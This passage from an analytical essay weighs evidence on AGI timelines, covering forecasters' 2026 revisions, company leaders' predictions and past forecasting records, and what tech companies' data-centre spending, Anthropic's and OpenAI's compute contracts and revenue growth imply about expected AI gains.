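- Keeping only those runs of their own model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up gave February 2027, or later if the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

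The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on evidence about one company over one year. The update itself is also questionable, because when something seems to happen that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model was mainly at fault, though they call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary. But if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's wide range, the group's August forecasts were about right.

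### Company leaders

Company leaders are more willing to say that AGI is near than to give a probability for a date. Anthropic, whose forecast is the most specific, expects powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but puts the chance that it comes true at about 6%. The deadline is months away, and models still meet only part of Amodei's description of powerful AI. In 2026, Hassabis estimated that AGI was four years away or less, which would mean by about 2030.

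Leaders also have a commercial interest in short timelines. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) points out that Anthropic is about to go public and benefits from appearing to accelerate. The same interest could influence which internal figures a company lets outsiders publish.

Even so, leaders' recent short-term predictions have been better than their incentives would suggest. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that leaders had been only a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's four years by the same factor gives 2030 to 2038. The rule may not hold for four-year predictions, but it suggests that his forecast could be seriously overconfident and still come true within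 the decade.

### Who moved in 2026, and why

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed several of the sceptics described earlier, used to be fairly sceptical too. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November he expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought this could plausibly happen in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

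Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. Critics such as the philosopher Toby Ord had observed that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He says AI research needs it even less, because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better. Many advances have also come from combining existing ideas. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

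This is a good argument for expecting AI to have many useful research ideas, but it is less convincing about speed, because testing those ideas may still require expensive experiments. Patel also cites figures from Anthropic in which its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. That is a remarkable change in six months, although Anthropic decides what counts as leading.

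Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an even shorter forecast. In an interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The interview helped persuade the mathematician Olle Häggström to shorten his timelines again, to the point where huge changes might be months away (Häggström, 2026, *Timelines are getting crazy short*).

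Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting, partly because they had ignored months of similar reports from the companies. The people who changed their forecasts also influence one another. Patel's essay thanks one of the *AI 2027* writers for help, and Häggström was responding to Patel's podcast. Several forecasts changing in the same fortnight are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, had already complained in September that the culture around the leading laboratories amplifies every concern about AI, and that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 had not appeared when expected.

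Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) he disagrees with what others concluded from them. He argues that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which doesn't show whether automated researchers would soon master everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that somebody has to collect. He also suspects that Anthropic had more compute for experiments, and that this caused some of the acceleration. The first point seems stronger, and it would hold even if every number in METR's report were right.

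Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In a discussion with Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving its own software enormously without more chips. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely in the next three years. But his 20% estimate is still substantial, and the two men are closer than headlines about "2027" and "2040" suggest.

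The main forecasts are converted below to a single deadline. Most are rough estimates inferred from answers to other questions, and their definitions of AGI differ.

| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Researchers in 2023, every occupation | Under 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Under 20% |
| Researchers in 2023, every task | About 28% |
| Erdil, full automation, November 2026 | Under 50% |
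| Metaculus, "general" AI, second half of 2026 | About 75% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026, without a major slowdown | More than 35–65%, which covers only the period before 2028 |

### How much the record is worth

Two founders of the field made its most famous bad predictions. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985 and Minsky's in the 1990s. People often cite these predictions to show that AGI is always twenty years away, although many of the two men's contemporaries in the 1972 poll correctly expected it to take at least 50 years. Simon and Minsky also had no working system that came close to what they described, so their failure is more a reason to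 be wary of confident experts than evidence about the systems of 2026.

Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction. In a survey of more than a thousand researchers from December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prizes was about 2054. They were 28 years out. Todd gives several other examples:

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
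|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

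Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd says he erred partly because he doubted that the faster progress after 2024 would last. But he also forecast that the leading companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. Forecasters who expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now have been right.

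Some predictions about AI itself were also too early. In 2023 Metaculus forecasters expected a weakly general AI by January 2026, and the question is still open. Cotra's January forecast of time horizons was too low, and in March she overcorrected. She guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, and in November they were at about 40 hours.

Kokotajlo's record is unusually good. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as almost entirely right. That assessment comes from a co-author, but it also lists specific misses. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted didn't come. How accurate *AI 2027* has been depends on the measure. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario,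 and the leading company's revenue has grown faster than in the scenario. Naam, using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work, calculates that the scenario implied 80% time horizons more than 110 times too long.

This record can't settle a ten-year forecast. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years later, and it came close in a little over one. If the Institute's experts were wrong about AGI by the same factor, their forecast of 2050 would become roughly 2031. But FrontierMath is a fixed list of problems with known answers, while AGI includes the kinds of work on which AI's progress is hardest to measure. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about how much work a model with those scores can take over. Researchers underestimated how quickly the technology would improve, which is a good reason to move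 the surveys' dates earlier, but how far to move them is a matter of judgement.

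## What data-centre spending says about expected gains

Companies that build data centres are risking far more money on AI than any forecaster is. Five American companies do most of the building: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. As of June 2026, the forecast for that year was $755 billion.

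In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that to spend this much, the companies must believe AI has made this kind of capital about 2.7 times as productive. Companies that believe this expect very large gains. But the calculation doesn't include a date for AGI, so the result would be the same whether a company expected AGI in 2028 or never.

### How much the companies are spending

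The figures below are in billions of dollars. The 2027 row is the Wachters' estimate, which they built from contracts, leases and public statements because none of the companies had issued a formal forecast.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
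| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast in June) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The total was equal to 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and 1.2% in 2025. On these forecasts it reaches 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% during the boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed. The recent percentages are somewhat too high, because the companies report worldwide spending and some of it goes on things like Amazon's warehouses.

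Plans have grown since June. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by late October Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The four plans total $720–740 billion, $30–50 billion more than in the table. Microsoft had trimmed its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of $828 billion, which leaves out Oracle and includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI.

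The companies have also committed to spend more than $3 trillion in later years, according to a Bloomberg count in October reported in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) ("AI infrastructure sets off an arms race"). About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's share exceeds $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. Meta's exceeds $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, some of which last 30 years. Some of the committed money is already counted in the annual figures, and some is for unrelated items such as licences for films and other content.

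This spending is using up most of the cash that the companies' other businesses generate. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which is the cash left after capital expenditure, at $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes partly to worries about the spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The managers ordering the data centres seem more confident than some of their shareholders.

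### From spending to a productivity jump

A profit-maximising company keeps buying chips until the last one only just pays for itself. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15% annual return on AI capital and that the capital loses 25% of its value each year, so the last dollar invested has to bring in 40 cents a year. If the chips become more productive, some purchases that would have lost money now bring in at least that much, and the company buys more.

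The paper's equation for output is

output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

so one more dollar of capital produces an extra

(1/3) × (productivity / capital)^(2/3)

The company invests until this equals 0.40. If productivity triples, capital has to triple too before the last dollar is again worth only 40 cents a year. The growth in the capital a company wants therefore reveals the growth in productivity that its managers believe in. The required return cancels out of this comparison, provided that it stays the same. The calculation then has four steps:

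1. The Wachters assume that in 2022 the companies were only replacing what wore out. If $155 billion replaced 25% of their capital, they owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of it.
2. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion, or 2,452 / 620 times the original stock.
3. Let m be the productivity multiple. The money has to replace a quarter of the old stock (0.25), enlarge the stock to m times its original size (m − 1), and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining years (0.75m). These add up to 1.75m − 0.75.
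4. Setting that equal to 2,452 / 620 and solving for m gives

m = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

The 0.75 is the part of the old stock that survives the first year, which the companies don't have to buy again. The 1.75 is the enlarged stock plus the replacement of a quarter of it each year for three years.

The October plans add $50 billion for 2026, which raises total spending to $2,502 billion and the multiple only slightly, to 2.73. The assumption about how fast AI capital loses value matters much more. If it lost 15% a year instead of 25%, the companies would have started with about $1,033 billion of capital, and the same spending would imply a multiple of only 2.22. Buildings last for decades, and Microsoft and Alphabet now expect their servers to last six years instead of four. But Amazon has cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology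 is changing so fast.

The 2022 baseline is also uncertain. If half of that year's spending had nothing to do with AI and has stayed constant since, AI spending has grown much faster than the total, and the multiple rises to about 4.4. But some of the new money buys no extra computing. Meta, for example, attributed an increase in its 2026 forecast mainly to higher component prices. Overall, the companies seem to be behaving as if AI capital had become at least twice as productive.

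The 2.69 figure applies only to AI capital, which was less than 1% of all American business capital in 2022, and not to the whole economy. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter suggests that some readers had missed this.

### Three scenarios and two coin flips

To turn the multiple into economic growth, Wachter and Wachter estimate that the AI sector produced about 3.1% of US output before the boom. If each jump in productivity eventually multiplies the sector's output by 2.69, and the rest of the economy is unaffected, then

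gain in GDP = 3.1% × (2.69^n − 1)

where n is the number of jumps, including the first. One jump adds about 5%, two add 19% and three add 57%. The paper's own figures are slightly higher, because its companies keep a little extra capital in case of further jumps.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | Gain in GDP by about 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
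| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

These gains come on top of ordinary growth. They exclude any benefit to other industries from cheap AI, so Jessica Wachter accepts that they are probably too low if the jumps happen. She likens the moderate scenario's yearly effect on growth to that of the 1990s computing boom.

Only the size of the first jump comes from the spending data. The Wachters assume that a further jump of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030. Wachter explains that nobody knows, and that a coin flip best represents this. A yes-or-no event is most uncertain when its chance is 50%. The coin flips stop after two years partly because many industry forecasts end in the early 2030s, and partly because the companies would be infinitely valuable if such large, frequent jumps continued for ever.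 After 2030 the chance falls to 4% a year, which the Wachters infer from share prices.

The trouble with this argument is that the answer depends on how someone divides up the time. A person who flips one coin for the whole two-year period, instead of one for each year, gets a yearly chance of about 29% and only a 9% chance of two jumps. Teddy Downey, who interviewed Wachter for the Capitol Forum, asked why the chance shouldn't be 30%, and nothing in the spending data rules that out. The average gain in GDP across the three scenarios changes a great deal with the chance that one picks:

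| Yearly chance of a further jump | No further jump | One | Two | Average gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 26% |
| 30% | 49% | 42% | 9% | 16% |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 9% |

The Wachters support the 50% by citing the wide range of AGI forecasts, including a Metaculus median of about 2028. That date fits the easier of the site's two AGI questions better than the harder one. In either case, the median is a forecast of when one system will pass a set of tests, not of when data centres will become 2.7 times as productive.

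The name "singularity" is also misleading if it suggests AGI, because the model measures only how much AI capital produces, not what AI can do. The paper does treat Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as equivalent to 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. Their combined output would be about $52 trillion a year, or 22 times the AI sector's output at the end of 2027. Reaching that level would take about three further jumps, while the most extreme of the three scenarios allows for two.

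### What else the companies could believe

In the main calculation, the jump happened before 2024 and the companies are catching up with it. Taken literally, this means they are spending in response to AI that already exists, and the spending is no evidence of what they expect next. Wachter and Wachter admit this is a simplification. The companies may be building partly for a jump they hope is coming.

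The paper's equations allow for that as well. If a company thinks productivity has a chance p of multiplying by m next year, the amount of capital it wants grows by a factor of

(1 − p + p × m^(2/3))^(3/2)

Several very different beliefs can make this factor equal 2.69:

| Belief about the jump | Size needed to justify the same capital |
|---|---|
| It has already happened | 2.7 times |
| It has a 50% chance of happening next year | 4.9 times |
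| It has a 10% chance of happening next year | 33 times |

A company in the bottom row thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing will happen, and still wants as much capital as one that is certain of a smaller gain. What the companies actually believe is probably a mixture of the rows. They already earn money from AI, so the first row must be part of the explanation, but Meta has named its research division Superintelligence Labs and presumably hopes for more. A 33-fold increase in the productivity of data centres might well require AGI, while a 2.7-fold increase might come from coding agents, better advertising and a lot of ordinary office software. We can't tell which the companies expect from total spending, because it depends on both how likely they think a gain is and how large they think it would be.

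### How much profit the data centres need to earn

On these assumptions, the five companies will own about 2.69 × $620 billion = $1.67 trillion of capital by the end of 2027. If each dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year, they will need about $667 billion a year in gross profit, meaning revenue minus running costs, before depreciation. About $417 billion of that would replace equipment as it loses value, and $250 billion would be the investors' return. With a required return of 8% and depreciation of 15%, the total falls to roughly $500 billion.

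AI revenue is still far below this. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites rough estimates of $40–60 billion for the industry's direct AI revenue in 2025, compared with about $300 billion of capital expenditure on AI. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $100 billion. If that doubled every year, it would reach $667 billion in spring 2029, more than a year after the period in the calculation ends. That would still be revenue, not profit, and the five companies would receive only part of it.

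However, AI doesn't have to earn the whole target. The original $620 billion of capital included warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers. By the same arithmetic, that capital had to earn $248 billion a year before the boom, and the businesses it served still exist. The extra profit AI has to bring in is therefore closer to $420 billion a year. Some of this won't be recorded as AI revenue. If AI helps Meta choose which advertisements to show, the gain appears as advertising income.

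Customers pay for AI only if it is worth more to them than it costs. If the five companies capture a third of the value that AI creates for its users, an extra $420 billion of profit requires about $1.3 trillion of value a year, and the full $667 billion requires $2 trillion. Automating programming wouldn't be enough, because all the software developers in the United States cost their employers about $450 billion a year, and a third of that is $150 billion. The companies need AI to save money across a large part of office work and in many countries. But $2 trillion is less than 2% of world output, and AI could plausibly create that much value while still being worse than people at many things, so the investment can pay off without AGI.

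Even a third of the value may be too optimistic. Companies that sell similar products compete on price, and cheaper models from other developers limit what any of them can charge. If the five companies kept only a tenth of the value, users would have to gain between $4 trillion and $7 trillion a year. Gains that large seem to require something close to AGI, and without them investors would lose money while their customers benefited.

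### Whether it is a bubble

Everything so far shows what managers believe, and they could be wrong. Telecoms companies in the 1990s also invested huge sums because they expected demand to soar. Dubach traces much of their confidence to a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. By 2001 only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use. Traffic eventually filled it, but that took about a decade, and dozens of companies went bankrupt in the meantime. Someone applying the same method to telecoms spending in 1999 would have found that managers expected demand to grow rapidly, but those managers were badly wrong about the timing.

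Jessica Wachter thinks that people can take this lesson too far. She points out that the cables are all in use today and that investing too little is also a mistake. The railways are the paper's main example of a boom that built too much but was still worthwhile. American companies had built 254,000 miles of track by 1916, and owners eventually abandoned about 63% of it. But most of that happened decades later, after cars and motorways had taken much of the traffic. Income per person nearly tripled while the network was growing.

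Neither comparison works well for chips. Fibre was still usable after lying unused for ten years, but an AI chip that loses a quarter of its value every year has only about 6% of it left after ten. A company that buys chips too early therefore can't just wait for demand to catch up. The buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer, but they are the smaller part of the cost. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment.

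One important difference from 2001 is that the companies are short of capacity. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found strong demand for AI in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of today's data centres are therefore unlikely to stand empty. Current demand is weaker evidence that the data centres the companies plan to open in 2028 will be used, especially since many of the biggest customers are AI developers that themselves depend on investors' money.

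The gains are also hard to find in national statistics. American workers' measured productivity has recently grown by about 2.5% a year, which looks like the start of a boom. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how hard businesses are working their existing staff and equipment. This is consistent with Wachter and Wachter, who write that the boom is in the investment data but not yet in the productivity data. A sector that produces 3% of output could become much more productive before the national figures showed it. But if the gains never appear, Wachter and Wachter write, the current build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

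### Whether the companies are racing each other

All five companies could also be right about the technology and still build too much. If each expects to win most of the market and builds enough to serve it, together they build several times what customers need.

The Wachters respond by repeating the calculation for each company separately, assuming that the company expects to be the only survivor and that all its spending is for its own use. The multiples are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Amazon's is low partly because its 2022 spending included many warehouses, and Oracle's is high because it started with almost nothing. Every company seems to expect a large gain, so the overall figure doesn't depend on one or two reckless spenders.

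That still doesn't answer the objection. A company's multiple shows how much more capital it thinks it can use profitably. The company might expect to use more because the technology has improved or because it will take business from its rivals. For example, suppose five equal companies each expect their share of the market to rise from 20% to 40%. Together they would own twice as much capital as the market could support, so only about 1.35 of a combined multiple of 2.69 would reflect a belief about technology. We can't tell from the real figures how much of the multiple comes from expected gains in market share, because no company publishes the share it is planning for.

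Fear of falling behind has a similar effect. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in 2024 that for his company the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg accepted in September 2025 that AI might be in a bubble, and Dubach notes that Meta spent $72 billion that year regardless. This can be perfectly rational. Suppose unnecessary data centres would cost a company $100 billion, while having too few when AI took off would cost it $1 trillion of existing business. It should build if it thinks the chance of AI taking off is above

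100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9%

If a company has a profitable search engine or cloud business to defend, its shareholders might reasonably prefer it to build data centres even though it probably won't need them. Its investment therefore reveals less confidence than a new company's would.

Spending could also understate the gains that companies expect. Wachter and Wachter point out that cautious managers may invest less than they should, and that companies with little competition may hold back capacity to keep prices high. But the companies building data centres are cutting into their cash reserves, borrowing more and planning further spending increases for 2027, so it is hard to believe that excessive caution is the bigger problem.

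### How much is ordinary cloud demand

Some of the new data centres will do work that has little to do with AI. Cloud companies rent out computers for everything from payroll to video streaming, and they were investing heavily before ChatGPT existed. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its ordinary computing, storage and networking.

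This can't explain most of the increase. The five companies' spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, and ordinary demand for cloud services didn't quintuple afterwards. In early 2026, Google's cloud business had a backlog of $460 billion, Microsoft had $627 billion of contracted business still to deliver and Oracle had $553 billion, much of it for AI. A cloud company with contracts like these has to speculate less about AGI, because it mainly needs to believe that its customers will be able to pay for the capacity they've ordered.

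The companies' statements to investors fit this reading. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results. In October 2026 the count was zero for both Amazon and Google, which together plan to spend more than $400 billion this year. The companies evidently think they can justify the money by pointing to customers who want more AI of roughly the present kind, though they may have good reasons not to mention superintelligence to shareholders who are already nervous.

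### Cahn's two probabilities

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia drew a much closer link between spending and AGI in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*. He was writing in 2025, when companies had begun to discuss building 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres, and he argued that only AGI could justify investment on that scale. The probability of AGI implied by the spending, which he called "market-implied", was rising, while the "science-implied" probability, which researchers would reach by thinking about the technology itself, seemed to be falling. Sutskever had said that pretraining was coming to an end, Karpathy was talking about a decade of agents, and Cahn thought new models were improving more slowly.

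The second half of this argument is out of date, since rapid progress in 2026 led many forecasters to expect AGI sooner. Revenue has also grown. Cahn put ChatGPT's at more than $12 billion a year and Anthropic's at more than $5 billion, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about six times that combined amount. Any gap between the two probabilities has probably narrowed because the scientific probability rose.

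Whether 100 gigawatts requires AGI depends on what it costs. Wachter and Wachter use $12.5 billion per gigawatt, so 100 gigawatts would cost $1.25 trillion. Their moderate scenario, in which AI makes no further jumps, has more capacity than that, at 141 gigawatts. But they also cite an estimate of up to $40 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost $4 trillion, close to the amount of capital in their transformative scenario, and 250 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. Cahn's claim is plausible for the largest plans at the highest prices, but wrong for the capacity that companies are paying for in 2026 and 2027. He partly allowed for this, since he thought Microsoft and Amazon were mainly interested in selling the AI that already existed.

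Cahn also worried that the spending could delay AGI. High salaries at the leading companies draw researchers out of universities, and the pressure for results within one to three years favours larger versions of whatever already works. If AGI needs a new method, putting nearly all the money and talent into one approach might make that method harder to find. But the same spending buys the chips that researchers need to test new ideas, and there is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger.

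We can't infer from data-centre spending how likely investors think AGI is, because data centres would earn money in many futures in which AGI never arrives. To estimate that probability and compare it with scientists' views, we would need an asset whose value depended much more specifically on AGI, or on the changes in growth that people expect it to bring.

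## What company contracts, share prices and interest rates say about timelines

Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI, so their contracts should be better evidence about timelines than Amazon's or Microsoft's spending. Their leaders also say AGI is near. If they fully believed it, one might expect their companies to rent every chip they could find, because AI that could do a Nobel Prize winner's work would be worth trillions of dollars.

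### Why Anthropic doesn't buy more compute

Patel put this objection to Dario Amodei in February 2026. Amodei had just said that he was at least 95% confident of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that the chance of getting it within one to three years was about even. He replied that he was much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or conceivably five, and a company has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them.

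Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) was then about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. On that trend it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To be ready for that demand, Anthropic would have had to commit to about $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. Amodei said that if revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion by the same date.

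An example shows how much a year's delay in demand matters. Suppose a firm has to decide in 2026 how much compute to rent for 2028. It expects customers to want $1 trillion of its services that year, but only $100 billion if demand arrives a year late. The firm has $100 billion in the bank. Every $100 billion of compute can support $150 billion of revenue, a ratio Amodei used as an illustration.

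| Compute rented for 2028 | Result if demand is on time | Result if demand is a year late |
|---|---|---|
| $667 billion | $333 billion profit | $567 billion loss, and bankruptcy |
| $150 billion | $75 billion profit | $50 billion loss, which the firm survives |

The large purchase has the higher average profit if the chance of demand arriving on time is above two-thirds. But a manager who is 90% sure it will still faces a one-in-ten chance of destroying the company, and might reasonably buy less. A cautious purchase therefore shows only that a firm isn't certain, to within a year or so, when its revenue will arrive. The firm may still expect AGI by 2036, since demand reaches $1 trillion by 2029 in both columns.

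Patel was not fully persuaded. He pointed out that a company with a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for customers, because it could have the geniuses start businesses or do AI research. Amodei thought the extra benefit of spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion would be too small to justify the risk. Patel also said that Anthropic's plans would suit someone who expected AI to take ten years to generate trillions of dollars of value. Amodei doesn't expect it to take that long, and finds it hard to see how the industry's revenue could fail to reach trillions before 2030, but Anthropic's purchases seem to fit either belief.

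### What the two companies have bought

Anthropic has since made $900.9 billion in lease and purchase commitments, nearly all for compute, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that about $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. That leaves about $120 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. By Amodei's ratio, Anthropic would need about $180 billion of annual revenue to support this, a little over twice its current run rate. So it can honour these contracts without AGI, even if its growth slows dramatically. It will probably sign more, but those it has signed so far are far smaller than the trillion-dollar purchase Amodei ruled out.

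These compute contracts are still risky. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for the compute whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. But Anthropic has large reserves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document the company published before selling shares to the public and finds that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The share sale in November brought in about $79 billion more.

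Buying too little computing capacity can also be expensive. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year, possibly at a large premium. Anthropic would presumably have arranged something cheaper if it had foreseen its own growth.

OpenAI has spent further ahead of its revenue than Anthropic. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026), and its operating loss was $567 million.

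OpenAI's larger losses could reflect great confidence in AGI or just disappointing sales, so they don't establish that it has shorter timelines. Amodei explained that AI companies have to choose how much compute to get before they know what demand will be. A company that underestimates demand makes a profit but has little compute left for research, while one that overestimates it makes a loss but has plenty.

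### Dating AGI from revenue

Some forecasters use the leading company's revenue to predict when AGI will arrive. They argue that:

1. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the end of 2025 and grows tenfold a year.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading company's revenue will be between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. On this trend, revenue reaches $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI arrives between those dates.

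Revenue has stayed above the trend so far. The first two reported figures below are from Epoch AI, and the others are from TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) ("Anthropic: annualised revenue about $81 billion at the end of October").

| Date in 2026 | Tenfold trend | Reported annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | $18 billion | $30 billion |
| Mid-May | $24 billion | About $45 billion |
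| End of September | $56 billion | $71 billion |
| End of October | $68 billion | $81 billion |

But the lead comes entirely from the first few months of the year. Since March, revenue has grown at a rate of about 5.5 times a year, and October's growth was equivalent to a little under fivefold. Anthropic has warned investors that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, notes. Starting from October's figure, slower growth changes the dates like this:

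| Growth per year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | December 2026 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 5 times | December 2026 | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| 3 times | January 2027 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| 2 times | February 2027 | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |

Every date in the table falls before 2036, but few companies keep doubling their revenue for seven years once it is already this large. If Anthropic's compute triples each year, tenfold revenue growth requires it to earn 3.3 times as much per unit of compute every year, or 11 times as much after two years. It can do this for a while by raising prices or using less compute for research. Some of Anthropic's growth may also come from customers switching from OpenAI, since Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) describes OpenAI's annualised revenue as stuck at about $50 billion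 for two months. Growth from switching can't continue for long, because Anthropic would run out of customers to take.

Companies' own forecasts have also been unreliable. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* found in 2025 that OpenAI's revenue was on course for $1.4 trillion in 2029, while the company projected $100–125 billion. Anthropic passed its most optimistic revenue projection for 2027, $34.5 billion, in the spring of 2026.

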